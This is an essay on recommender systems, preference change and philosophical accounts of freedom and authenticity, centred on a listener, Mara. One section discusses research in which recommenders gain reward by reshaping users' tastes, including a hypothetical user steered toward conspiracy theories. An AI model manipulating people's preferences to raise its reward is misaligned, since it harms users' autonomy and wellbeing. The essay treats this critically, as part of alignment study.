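Some engineers now set out to change people's tastes. In *ProRL*, Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026) train a recommender to lead a person, one acceptable step at a time, to an item that the platform has chosen. Their example takes a science-fiction fan to a comedy by way of *WALL-E* and *Zootopia*, and one case that motivates the work is a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue. The reward depends on how likely the person is to accept each step and how much their predicted interest in the target grows, but not on whether the person is better off. The predictions come from another recommender trained on past behaviour, so the results don't show that real people's tastes would change as predicted.

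To Mara, such a path could look just like the gradual route from pop through blues to Malian guitar. The paths would differ in who picked the destination and why. According to *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), most earlier work on guiding preferences doesn't clearly specify how the targets are chosen. The paper's own system picks them to give items fairer exposure. That aim is more public-spirited than selling a jazz catalogue, but it still isn't the listener's.

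### Eight candidates for the judge

The problem would remain even without a profit motive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards that a well-meaning designer might use. The table applies them to Mara, assuming that without the service she would have kept rating pop 8 and guitar 2.

| Whose ratings count | Result for Mara | Main drawback |
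|---|---|---|
| Mara at each moment | Guitar, if the plan exceeds seven months | Can reward changing her taste |
| Mara at the end | Guitar | Permits any change she ends up approving |
| Mara at the start | Pop | Holds her to a taste she might outgrow |
| Mara as she would have become without the service | Pop | Gives up on helping her go further |
| Mara at each moment, with no influence on her taste allowed | Pop | May leave the service little to do |
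| Mara at the next moment only | Pop | Can still influence her, and ignores later costs |
| One version of Mara that the designers trust | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every possible Mara, none of whom may be worse off than without the service | Pop | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommenders trained for long-run engagement come closest to the first standard. To show the danger of that standard, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. His first exposure is rated -100 and each later one 100, so over three steps the software gains by converting him. The researchers also point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers don't. If the software had instead led Mara to like guitar records, many people would approve. A designer therefore can't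 tell good influence from bad by the ratings alone.

Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It stops a system from planning to change someone gradually, but it also stops the system from accounting for gradual harm. A system that looks one step ahead will keep choosing clickbait, even though clickbait makes people trust and enjoy its recommendations less later on.

A confirming recommender that considers only the next choice will usually favor Mara's earlier tastes. If a friend made her curious about jazz, software that held her to her original ratings would steer her back to pop, even though relying on those ratings may seem safe. People can also protect their tastes themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, and under certain conditions the recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions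 directly. Mara might never have let the guitar record play if she had been one of these users.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that requiring every possible self to benefit would often rule out any action. They accept that systems will influence people and propose limits on how they do so. For example, a system shouldn't increase factual errors that shape what people want, or set their immediate wants against their deeper values. They add that people should endorse the result afterwards, though that condition alone faces the same objection as trusting the later Mara.

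Kanwal and Tran also propose a budget for influence. At each step, the designer measures the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline, then adds up these gaps. If Mara rates guitar 9 but would have rated it 2 under the baseline, the service uses 7 points of its budget each month the gap lasts. A two-month craze uses 14 points, and an interest that lasts a year uses 84. The rule therefore penalizes lasting interests more than passing ones, which is odd if the aim is to help people develop. Kanwal and Tran intend a second cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it applies to the same monthly gap, so it could forbid a large change even if the change took ten years.

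How much of its budget the service uses depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system, the baseline might be a human tutor. For Mara, it might be a friend who lends her records. If that friend would have brought her to love Malian guitar in the same few months, the service would have used almost none of its budget.

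## Freedom as having more possibilities

When a friend lends Mara records, she has more she could play, even if she dislikes them all. On one long-standing view, freedom consists of such possibilities, whatever the person wants. If so, the earlier and later Mara could agree that the guitar record made her freer but disagree about whether it made her better off.

Isaiah Berlin first treated freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, but later saw that this definition would let people become freer just by wanting less. In the 1969 introduction to a volume of his essays, he made freedom depend on how many doors are open, how wide they are open and where they lead, whether or not the person cares to go through them. Mara can search for Malian guitar music on either service, so that door is open on both. It is open wider on the second, because a record that starts by itself takes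 less effort to hear than one she has to look up.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a difference is worth measuring. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter argues that freedom has value apart from the particular things it allows, so it makes sense to ask how much of it a person has overall. He considers combinations of actions, because someone with £20 may be able to buy a record or a concert ticket but not both. He compares the combinations open to a person with those that other people prevent. He measures actions by their physical extent, to keep opinions about what is worth doing out of the total. The guitar record would add very little to that total, since playing it is physically much like playing anything else.

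Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), asks only whether a person has an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he can't decide anything important, and more choices of that sort wouldn't help him. Raz also thinks a town flat and a suburban house offer more of a choice than hundreds of identical houses. By his standard, Mara has enough options on either service, because she has plenty to choose from outside music.

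### Options a person has never heard of

Nobody stops Mara from searching for a Malian guitarist by name, but she doesn't know any names. Similarly, nobody might stop her from entering the right code into a stranger's safe, but she could open it only by luck. She is better off with the music because she could type "Mali" and look around, but she has no reason to do so.

If a person's options are whatever nobody prevents them from choosing, the recommendation gave Mara no new options and only pointed to one she already had. This definition keeps freedom separate from knowledge, but it oddly implies that a prisoner was free to leave between midnight and dawn if the jailer unlocked the cell for those hours without telling them.

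If instead only known options count, then the recommendation did add one, and the jailer gets no credit. But a government could then ban every book its citizens had never heard of without making them less free, and the more ignorant it had kept them, the less its bans would reduce their freedom.

Since each definition fails in one of these cases, it seems better to keep track of both what is open to a person and what she knows to be open. The guitar record added to what the listener knew to be open without changing what was open. A service that deleted its Malian music would reduce what is open to its listeners, even if none of them noticed.

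How much a recommendation adds to what someone knows depends on what would have happened without it. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) quotes an early definition of serendipity by Herlocker and colleagues, which requires that the person "might not have otherwise discovered" the item. The service gave Mara a new option if she would never have come across the record otherwise, but it only helped her discover it a week sooner if her friend was going to play it for her the following week.

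The song also took up time she could have spent listening to something else. If the service had instead played a 1990s pop song she didn't know, she would still have learned of one new option. By a simple count of options, either recommendation would increase her freedom equally.

### Why counting options fails

The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed in 1990 how easily one can be led to that simple count. They asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, and started from three axioms:

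- **No choice:** all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because a person with one option has no choice.
- **More is better:** two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom looks harmless, but the no-choice and independence axioms together imply that a pop song Mara knows and a remastered version of it offer exactly as much freedom as the pop song and the Malian guitar record. The no-choice axiom implies that the remaster alone offers as much freedom as the guitar record alone. Independence implies that they remain equal when the original pop song is added to each.

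The same steps work for sets of any finite size. Swapping one option for another never changes a set's rank, so all sets of equal size tie. Larger sets rank higher. The pop song and the remaster offer more freedom than the pop song alone, and this stays true when the guitar record is added to both, so three options offer more freedom than two. Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of options.

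They blamed the independence axiom for this result rather than accepting that freedom should be measured by counting options. In their example, a traveller who can go only by train has no choice, and neither does one who can go only by blue car. Adding a red car seems to help the first traveller more than the second, but independence rules this out. The axiom doesn't account for how an added option relates to the existing ones, which is what distinguishes the remaster from the guitar record.

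A better measure therefore has to include diversity. Martin Weitzman, an economist studying which endangered species to save, proposed a measure of diversity in 1992. Roughly, each item added to a set contributes its distance from the most similar item already in it. Suppose a single song has a diversity of 1, the remaster is 0.05 away from the original, and the guitar record is 0.9 away from both.

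| What Mara can choose from | Number of options | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Pop song | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pop song and its remaster | 2 | 1.05 |
| Pop song and guitar record | 2 | 1.90 |
| All three | 3 | 1.95 |

The measure is now consistent with common sense, but it requires distances between options. A recommender already calculates these from its lists of numbers. Those lists often come from data on who plays what, so two records that sound nothing alike can count as close because the same people like them. The electronic music experiment suggests that distances also change with the listener's knowledge. If Mara learns to tell one Malian guitarist from another, her options become more diverse even though the catalogue stays the same.

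Diversity is also a flawed measure of freedom because it rewards anything strange. An hour-long recording of a dentist's drill differs greatly from both pop and Malian guitar, so adding it would raise total diversity considerably. Amartya Sen made a related objection to counting options, which is that three options a person considers bad, awful and gruesome would offer as much freedom as three she considers good, terrific and wonderful. Carter could answer that Sen is describing how good the options are, and that a person can be very free to do things she has no wish to do. This answer is consistent, but it makes freedom less useful as a standard for recommenders, because a service could increase its customers' freedom by adding noises that nobody wants to hear.

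### Keeping options for tastes one may acquire

The economist David Kreps gave a reason to value options that doesn't depend on measuring distances. In a 1979 paper on what he called "preference for flexibility", he considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. An example is someone who books a restaurant without knowing what she will feel like eating. Kreps proved that if people's preferences among menus meet certain conditions, they behave as if they imagined several possible future tastes and asked how good the best item on the menu would be under each. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

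Value of a menu = sum over future tastes of (probability of the taste × rating of the best item under it)

In the earlier example, Mara will rate pop 8 and guitar 2 if her taste stays the same, and pop 5 and guitar 9 if it changes. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will change. A service with only pop is then worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 to her, and a service with both is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.3. Adding guitar music makes the service worth 1.2 more to her, even though she doesn't yet know whether she will want it.

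The remaster adds nothing, since Mara would rate it about the same as the original under either taste. The dentist's drill also adds nothing, assuming she would never come to enjoy it. Kreps's approach therefore handles both duplicates and worthless variety correctly. It does make freedom depend on wants again, but these now include wants that a person might come to have.

Kreps's calculation takes the chances of future tastes as given, but a recommender like Mara's service helps to determine them. If the service plays her only pop, the chance that she becomes a guitar lover may fall from 0.3 to 0.02. The changed Mara would prefer guitar to pop by 4, so the guitar music is then worth only 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 to her. It is still in the catalogue, but the service has made it nearly worthless to her by making it unlikely that she will ever want it.

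Once Mara is certain to prefer guitar, having pop songs available also adds no value on this calculation, since she would choose guitar every time. To preserve her flexibility, a service would have to maintain both tastes, perhaps by playing some pop even after she had moved on from it. Nothing would lead the exploratory service to do this unless someone designed it to, just as nothing would otherwise lead the confirming service to play guitar.

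Kreps also assumed that a larger menu is never worse. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped this assumption in a 2001 paper on temptation. In their model, people may prefer a smaller menu because they expect to give in to something on the larger one or to find resisting it unpleasant. Mara might reasonably choose a service without celebrity clips for the evenings when she wants to watch a documentary. A large choice of news may cause a different problem. *A legal cure for news choice overload* (2024) argues that choice overload transfers power to algorithms, which harms the autonomy that more choice was supposed to serve. People who can't cope with the whole menu let software choose from it, so the options that remain open to them have less and less effect on what they read.

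### Feeling that anything could happen

Mara could have a large, varied menu, know what was on it, and still feel that her evening was already settled. In *Spontaneous Freedom* (2022), the philosopher Jonathan Gingerich describes the opposite feeling, which people express with phrases like "free as a bird". He thinks moral philosophers have neglected it because they mostly study the freedom needed for moral responsibility or for a legitimate state.

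His main example comes from Virginia Woolf's novel *Mrs. Dalloway*. Peter Walsh, who has lived in India for years, has come to London to arrange a divorce. Late one morning he stands in Trafalgar Square. Almost nobody knows he is in the city, and his reasons for coming suddenly seem unreal to him. For an hour or so, he feels that he has escaped from being exactly who he is and could wander down any of "endless avenues".

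Gingerich finds several conditions in this episode, and the most important is openness. Peter doesn't know what he will do next, and he isn't following a plan that he or anyone else has made. He also notices that there is no plan, which distinguishes his stroll from a habit. When Gingerich makes coffee in the morning, he doesn't deliberate about grinding the beans, but he doesn't feel that his life is opening up either.

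Another condition is non-alienation, which means that Peter experiences the stroll as his own and not as something alien forces are making him do. This is a weaker requirement than in many accounts of autonomy, which would demand that he examine his desires and endorse them.

The last condition is the absence of obligation. A lunch appointment would have spoiled Peter's hour, but Gingerich doesn't think every duty prevents someone from feeling free. Someone who has to vacuum up cat hair before allergic friends arrive may still feel free doing it, if she can vacuum however she likes and dance as she goes.

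Mara is in much the same position at the sink. She has to wash up, but nobody cares what she listens to or whether she sings. Her pop songs probably resemble the coffee, because she plays them without deciding to and without feeling that anything else might happen. But an old song can also set off an evening of dancing that nobody planned, so a confirming recommender doesn't rule out spontaneous freedom. An unfamiliar record doesn't guarantee it either. If Mara lets the record run while she thinks about work, she hears something new but feels no freer.

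Spontaneous freedom also varies in scope, intensity and length. A person may wonder what to do with her life, or with her day off. Gingerich thinks the freedom of wondering what to do in the five minutes between lectures hardly matters. The freedom of choosing a song is nearly as minor, although a song can lead to larger things, as the Belarusian band did for the man who now goes to new wave parties.

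According to Gingerich, spontaneous freedom is valuable partly because it confirms to people that their own histories haven't trapped them. A recommender that suggests more of what a person already likes keeps returning her to her history. A service that recommends the unfamiliar may therefore support spontaneous freedom better, if a service can do so on purpose.

### Planned surprises

Gingerich imagines that an evil genius has arranged for Peter to fall in love, travel to London and take exactly this stroll. Peter would feel just as free, but he would be wrong about his situation, because someone had planned his walk. Gingerich reserves the term "spontaneous freedom" for experiences that are accurate in this respect. He thinks inaccurate ones may still have some value, but typically less. As evidence that accuracy matters, he points out that Peter would probably be dismayed to learn about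 the evil genius.

Mara's service might look like that genius, because it inserted the record and may have predicted that she would like it. *Engineering Serendipity through Recommendations of Items with Atypical Aspects* (2025) describes earlier work on a language model called SerenGPT. Its developers used a language model to condense people's long histories into profiles, then trained the system to predict which items a person would find serendipitous and to match human judgements of serendipity. A record that feels like a lucky find to the listener could therefore be the item that such a system scored highest for serendipity. Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI's power to guide people "in directions predetermined by underlying algorithms" "hypersuasion", and gives recommender systems as an example.

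An obvious reply is that Gingerich allows inspiration to come from outside the self. Artists who feel inspired by a muse don't regard their work as alien. Peter feels as if another hand were pulling strings inside his brain, and is delighted. So Mara can be unalienated from her new interest even though the service started it.

This reply answers only half of the objection. It shows that an outside source is compatible with non-alienation, but Peter could be completely at home in his stroll and still be following the evil genius's script. A defense of the planned surprise must also show that it can meet the condition of openness.

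Gingerich adapts an argument about free will by the philosopher Derk Pereboom and considers four histories that could lead Peter to take the same stroll. In the first, neuroscientists press a button that makes him take this route and feel free while he does. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to take it. In the third, the way his community brought him up caused the stroll, and in the fourth, the laws of nature and the past did. According to Pereboom's kind of argument, no principled line separates these cases, so if Peter lacks freedom in one, he lacks it in all. Gingerich draws a line between the second and third cases because the neuroscientists planned this stroll, whereas the community only made Peter the sort of person who takes strolls.

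People can still be spontaneous when someone else intends them to be. Gingerich thinks parents could cultivate a child's creativity without making the grown child's freedom an illusion. In his dissertation, *Freedom's Spontaneity* (2018), he adds that games can predictably give people at least a limited experience of spontaneous freedom, even though nobody can produce the experience at will. A game's designer makes the board and the rules but leaves the moves to the players.

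Recommenders can work with or without a script for the user. The system by Hou and colleagues leads people to items the platform has chosen. If a system like that had taken Mara from pop through blues to one particular guitar record, it would have been following a script that set both the final record and the steps toward it. A service that sets aside one play in twenty for unfamiliar music has no such script. It ensures that she will sometimes hear something strange, and she decides what to do about it.

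Gingerich's account gives little support to the objection that no human planned Mara's route even in the scripted case, because software calculated it and nobody at the company has heard of her. He thinks racist and sexist norms can work as scripts when they specify narrowly enough how someone should live, even if no individual or organisation wrote them. He does say that people have to be involved somehow in creating a plan, but the engineers who chose the target and the reward clearly were.

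The effect of prediction alone is less clear. Suppose the service has no target for Mara but correctly predicts that she will love this record, look up the guitarist and buy a concert ticket in the spring. Gingerich notes that some readers may think a sufficiently specific prediction would take away an activity's originality even if nobody had planned the activity, and he leaves the question open. The answer may depend on how the service uses the prediction. A friend who knows Mara well can guess that she will love a record without making her love any less spontaneous, but she might feel it was less spontaneous if the friend arranged her whole spring around that guess.

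Peter's likely dismay suggests a test that also works for services, which is to ask how people would react if they found out how a recommendation reached them. Mara probably wouldn't mind learning that the service plays everyone the occasional unfamiliar song. But if she learned that it had selected this record eight months earlier and timed each step towards it, she might feel that the discovery wasn't her own. The test is imperfect, because people can get used to almost anything and some would be flattered by the attention, but it does identify the feature that should matter on Gingerich's account.

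The easiest way to avoid a script is to choose at random, but random choices turn up fewer things a person enjoys. Suppose Mara would come to enjoy one in a hundred unfamiliar songs picked at random, and one in ten picked by good software. If she heard 20 unfamiliar songs a month, she would find one she liked about every five months with random picks and about two a month with the software. As the software's predictions improve, she discovers more songs she likes, but there is less room for anything the software didn't foresee.

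Some designs avoid the worst of this trade-off. The software could choose a general area of music and let Mara explore it herself, for instance by showing her fifty unfamiliar records at once. *RecField* did something similar with films, placing recommendations in a spatial layout where users could come across them by chance. Mara could also ask for surprises by pressing a "surprise me" button. She would be planning only to be surprised, which settles no more about her evening than Peter's decision to go for a walk.

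### Leaving some abundance unfiltered

All these designs still filter what people come across. *Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024), an article in the *American Philosophical Quarterly*, accepts that information overload does harm but argues that abundant online spaces also give people valuable opportunities for spontaneous freedom. It questions the usual assumption that online abundance is only a problem for recommenders to solve. Recommenders should therefore reduce the harm without removing the opportunities.

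Gingerich suspects that spontaneous freedom requires a fairly large set of options, which sets him apart from existentialists who looked for self-creation in choices between two. When people face only two or three options, they feel able to evaluate each one, so they feel some pressure to step back, compare them and pick the best. Nobody can do this with endless options. A row of five recommended films may be easier to use than a catalogue of 7,000, but it encourages the viewer to compare and judge, while the catalogue encourages her to wander if its size doesn't make her give up.

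The main difficulty is whether it does make her give up. The harm that *A legal cure for news choice overload* describes comes from the same abundance. Gingerich says that the endless avenues of breakfast cereal in a supermarket give people a tepid experience of spontaneous freedom at most, and much of an unfiltered music service is probably closer to the cereal than to Trafalgar Square. Circumstances also matter, since Peter has money and an empty morning, and Gingerich argues that people without security are more likely to meet uncertainty with anxiety. A parent with 20 minutes before bedtime may want the row of five.

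These points count against making everyone search an unfiltered catalogue, but not against keeping one available. They also suggest keeping it separate from the feed a person uses when she is short of time, so that she can browse it when she has more. Jesse and Jannach's point about ordering implies that some items would have an advantage even there, but an alphabetical or random order wouldn't favour them because of anything the service knew about her.

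Readers can make unplanned discoveries in a library even though its books are arranged in order. Krook (2025), in *Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms*, opens with the University of Sydney's decision in 2011 to start removing books from its Fisher Library to make room for laptops. He wants online platforms to revive some of the chaos and randomness of the early internet. Librarians, by contrast, had arranged every book by subject. But they used the same arrangement for all readers and didn't know who would reach for one book and notice the one beside it. A recommender can't easily leave discoveries to chance in this way, because it arranges items separately for each person and rearranges them after every visit.

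A service could still offer a fixed shelf that was the same for everyone. Mara might find nothing there for months. If she did find a Malian guitar record, no one would have planned it, and she could return to see what stood next to it. Who should have the power to require such a shelf is a political question. In *Is Spotify Bad for Democracy?*, Gingerich (2022) argues that American free-speech law, properly interpreted, would even encourage some regulation of this kind.

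## Freedom as living by one's own desires or as becoming someone new

Even if Mara found her Malian record on a shelf that nobody had arranged for her, she might wonder whether the taste it started was really her own, and why that should matter. On one view she is free when she lives by her own desires, and on another when she becomes someone her old desires would never have led to. Brusseau argues that recommenders now make people choose between these two kinds of freedom.

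### Brusseau's dilemma

He starts his argument with convenience, which he thinks recommenders perfect to the point of euphoria. Mara's first service, for example, would play the right pop song every time, before she had thought of it.

Software that satisfies Mara so reliably seems to have found something stable in her, and Brusseau holds that algorithms and data can now capture a kind of personal authenticity. They locate her core preferences, then reinforce them with options like those that satisfied her before. In an interview, *When Freedom and Authenticity Diverge*, he explains why this undermines the usual reason for wanting freedom. Traditionally, freedom mattered because people used it to work out who they were, an idea he finds in Heidegger. But if data sometimes reveal who people are better than their own trial and error does, anyone who overrules a good prediction becomes less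 authentic. "In crude terms", he says, people are better off letting Netflix choose their next film.

Freedom therefore needs a new purpose, and Brusseau suggests that people use it to become someone new. A recommender can help by provoking interests they have never had. In the same interview he admires travellers such as Isabelle Eberhardt and Jack Kerouac, who set off because they didn't know what they would find. He is defending technological innovation there, but the example shows what he values in the unknown. Someone who buys a one-way ticket to a random town isn't looking for anything in particular, so a recommender couldn't have picked the town from a record of her past choices.

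Mara can therefore either have an identity that software keeps confirming, with the euphoria that brings, or keep becoming someone else and give up the comfort of a service that is always right about her.

Brusseau writes that recommenders of the provoking kind deny the existence of an authentic self. The most natural reading is that Mara's listening has no core set of preferences beneath it that she could discover or the data could reveal. Her current taste for pop is no more "really her" than whatever she likes next, so she doesn't betray herself by changing. On this reading she still has memories, habits and a character, but none of them is grounds for ruling out a different future.

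The two sides of the dilemma are hard to reconcile. If Mara has no authentic self, the confirming service has captured only her habits, and she loses no authenticity by leaving it. If she does have one, the exploratory service leads her away from it, and she does lose authenticity. Brusseau could answer that each kind of system produces the identity it assumes, so a service that treats pop as Mara's core makes it so by playing little else. That is plausible, but it weakens his second step, because the software would then be creating the self it appears to discover.

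Cadelo (2024), in *The Power of Algorithms to Redefine Human Autonomy*, describes three studies by a research group led by Gediminas Adomavicius. In two of them, the researchers asked people to watch and rate an episode of a television show after showing them a rating that was supposedly a recommendation. The researchers made up the ratings in one study and used a well-known algorithm to personalize them in the other. The third study used jokes. In all three, the ratings people saw significantly influenced the ratings they gave. A system that learns from such answers partly learns its own predictions. Cadelo also points out that clicks always come from a person's present self, so a profile tends to miss what that person hopes to become.

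*better than they know themselves* (2023) argues that part of being a subject is relating to oneself with limited and biased understanding, so someone who knew Mara perfectly would, in a sense, not know her at all. That claim is hard to assess, and Brusseau needs only the weaker one that data sometimes predict people's satisfaction better than they can. But even a profile that accurately predicts what will satisfy Mara might not show which of those satisfactions she would call her own.

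### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a way to draw that distinction. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as play a pop song. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting to want Malian guitar music. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. To show that someone can have a second-order desire without such a volition, he imagined a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug.

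Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that Frankfurt modelled freedom of the will on freedom of action. Roughly, a person acts freely when she can do what she wants, and her will is free when she can will what she wants to will. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it has a will he doesn't want. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

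On this account, whether Mara's new taste is her own depends on what she thinks of it. If she is glad to be someone who loves this music, and wants that love to decide what she plays, the taste is her own. If she plays the record every night while wishing she would practise the piano instead, she is closer to the unwilling addict. On many evenings she may have no opinion about what plays while she washes up. She is then like the wanton, as most people are about background music, so the account doesn't settle much about what a recommender does for them.

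Frankfurt required more than a match between the two levels of desire. Course notes from Pomona College quote his remark that a person may feel the lack of free will on realizing that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". Suppose Mara had wanted broader tastes for years without doing anything about it, and the service then supplied them. She would have the desires she wanted, but only by luck. To exercise free will in Frankfurt's sense, she would need to help bring the match about, even if only by choosing the exploratory service in order to broaden her tastes.

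He was much less demanding about where desires come from. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, call views like his "internalist", because they judge a motive only by whether it fits the rest of a person's psychology. On these views, people stay autonomous as long as they endorse what moves them, whatever its origin. This allows for tastes that began with somebody else, as nearly all tastes do. It is a drawback, though, when the same source supplies both the desire and the endorsement. If the service labels its guitar playlist "for curious listeners", Mara may come to want to be a curious listener and endorse her new taste for that reason. Her taste will then count as autonomous even though the company helped produce her endorsement.

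### Learning where a desire came from

John Christman's 1991 paper *Autonomy and Personal History* tries to repair this by looking at how the desire developed. A desire passes his test only if the person would not have resisted the process had she paid attention to it as it happened. Her ability to reflect critically on the process must also have been uninhibited, and she must be minimally rational, which Cadelo explains as having no manifestly inconsistent beliefs or desires, though her beliefs may be false. In later work Christman framed the test in terms of alienation, so a desire fails if she would feel estranged from it after reflecting on its history.

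Suppose Mara learns that the service put the record between two familiar songs and counted her letting it play as interest, and that the company hoped variety would keep her subscribing. She might not mind. If she then learned that the company had bought an exclusive catalogue of Malian music and led her to it in planned steps, she might be furious but still not disown the music, because she can resent how the company treated her without feeling that the desire is foreign to her. She would be more likely to disown the celebrity clips, particularly if she had watched them at two in the morning, when she was too tired to think about whether to watch another.

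Christman's test also applies to her love of pop, which owes a lot to the radio and to earlier software. If she had seen that taste forming, she might have resisted it more than she resisted the guitar record. Long-standing tastes therefore have no automatic advantage under the test, but they dominate the data that a confirming recommender uses to infer her core preferences.

The test raises again the earlier question of which Mara should judge a change of taste. By the time she reflects on how she came to love guitar music, she already loves it, which may make her lenient. The test is also hard to carry out, because she can rarely learn why the software chose a track. Her ignorance doesn't make the taste inauthentic, since the test depends on what she would think if she knew, but it does mean that neither she nor the company can be very sure of the answer.

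Some feminist philosophers think that tests of this kind overlook the conditions under which people form their desires. Cadelo discusses Marina Oshana, who holds that autonomy also requires a relevant set of options and relationships that give people the security to pursue their aims. By her standard, a listener who depends on one company's feed for everything unfamiliar is less autonomous than one whose friends also lend her records, even if both would endorse the same tastes.

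### Six explanations for one view

Brown uses Frankfurt's idea in an account of authenticity with several dimensions, so a person can be more authentic in one respect than in another. He concentrates on volitional alignment, which means acting on the desires one reflectively endorses, and self-understanding, which means knowing what those desires are or knowing enough about oneself to form good ones. He calls the account minimal and mentions other possible dimensions, such as expressing oneself without worrying about convention, as children do.

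On this account, a person's authentic self is the one she aspires to be, even if she seldom manages it. Someone who gives in to a bad habit every day is therefore failing each time to be herself. Brown rejects the assumption behind Brusseau's second step because a completely accurate record of Mara's habits could still misrepresent who she is.

Brown imagines scrolling past one video and then stopping for twelve seconds on another. He offers six explanations for this behaviour to show how little a system learns from it.

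| Why the person stopped on *y* | What they would want next |
|---|---|
| They enjoy such videos | More like *y* |
| It caught their eye, and they have no considered preference | Either kind |
| It caught their eye, but they think such videos waste time | More like *x* |
| It caught their eye, but they think both kinds waste time | Something else, *z* |
| Their spouse was talking to them, and they weren't watching | Unknown |
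| They watched it because they hated it | Nothing like *y* |

A system that treats the twelve seconds as interest will recommend more videos like *y* in all six cases. That recommendation will be right in the first case and harmless in the second. Brown concludes that recommenders which rely mainly on such signals set people against their own second-order desires by design. He compares this to Amartya Sen's point that nobody can tell by watching a smoker light up whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed.

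The six cases aren't equally serious, though. Over thousands of videos, interruptions by a spouse are more or less random, so a good model can average them out. It can't do that with eye-catching videos that people regret, because they keep attracting attention. There is also evidence that many people have second-order desires about their feeds strong enough to act on. Brown notes that in the experiment on digital addiction described earlier, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them into the final weeks. Overall, the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

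Mara's first hearing of the guitar record resembles the case of the talking spouse. She let it run because her hands were wet, and the service presumably logged a complete play. Without that misreading, it would have been less likely to play her the music again, and she might never have come to love it. Misread signals can therefore lead people to desires they later endorse. But nobody could rely on such mistakes as a policy, since they also fill other people's feeds with clips they despise.

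### Learning about oneself from a feed

Brown's other dimension, self-understanding, gives recommenders a more positive role. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose attraction to men has faded into the background. Hao notices that much of what social media shows him seems aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his online behavior must resemble theirs, and begins to want to explore that side of himself. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* suggests that the algorithms detected signs House had missed, though it adds that plenty of people who enjoy films with such themes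 aren't gay or bisexual.

Feeds can also mislead. Brown's second invented case is Farah, who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed includes a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. She infers that she still behaves like one, so she sees less of her relatives. But the software may have chosen the content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. If so, she has distanced herself from her family to suppress a trait she never had.

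How much Farah should conclude from her feed depends on how often it would look like this if she were wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 women like her browse like conservatives, and 180 of those 200 see a lot of conservative content. If the software relies heavily on location, 360 of the other 800 might see it too. Only 180 of the 540 women with such a feed, or a third, would be right to draw Farah's conclusion. If the software ignored location and only 40 of the 800 saw the content, 180 out of 220, or 82%, would be right. Farah's feed looks the same in both cases, which is why Brown wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "users like you".

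The software may not use categories that anyone would recognize. In 2018 some Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to be tailoring recommendations to their race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for anyone's race, so the pattern had probably emerged from viewing data. People also readily invent explanations for their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many then explained why they had chosen it. People who do this could easily find reasons to believe that mistaken recommendations reflect who they are.

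Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a slower version of this. A recommender sorts people into categories, and repetition can make a category central to how they see themselves. Someone may come to feel like a fan of a genre that had not mattered much to them before. If Mara starts telling people that she is "a world music person" because the service keeps offering her playlists by that name, she may have learned something about herself or just picked up a label.

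### Doyle's objection and Brown's reply

The philosopher Casey Doyle thinks people can go wrong even when the software is right about them. Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) draws a parallel with criminal law. If a court convicted someone because people like him usually commit such crimes, he could object that he was entitled to be an exception. Doyle thinks people feel the same entitlement when an algorithm generalizes about their minds.

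Doyle's main example is the Amazon Halo, a wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be odd to say "I'm angry" just because the band had detected anger. People normally presume that what someone says about her own current state of mind is right. In *There's Something About Authority*, Doyle holds that anyone who disputes such a claim has to explain how the person went wrong. In *Listening to algorithms*, he defends agentialism, which roughly traces this authority to the fact that it is up to people what they believe, want and intend. On this view, someone who lets an algorithm settle these things has stopped making up her own mind.

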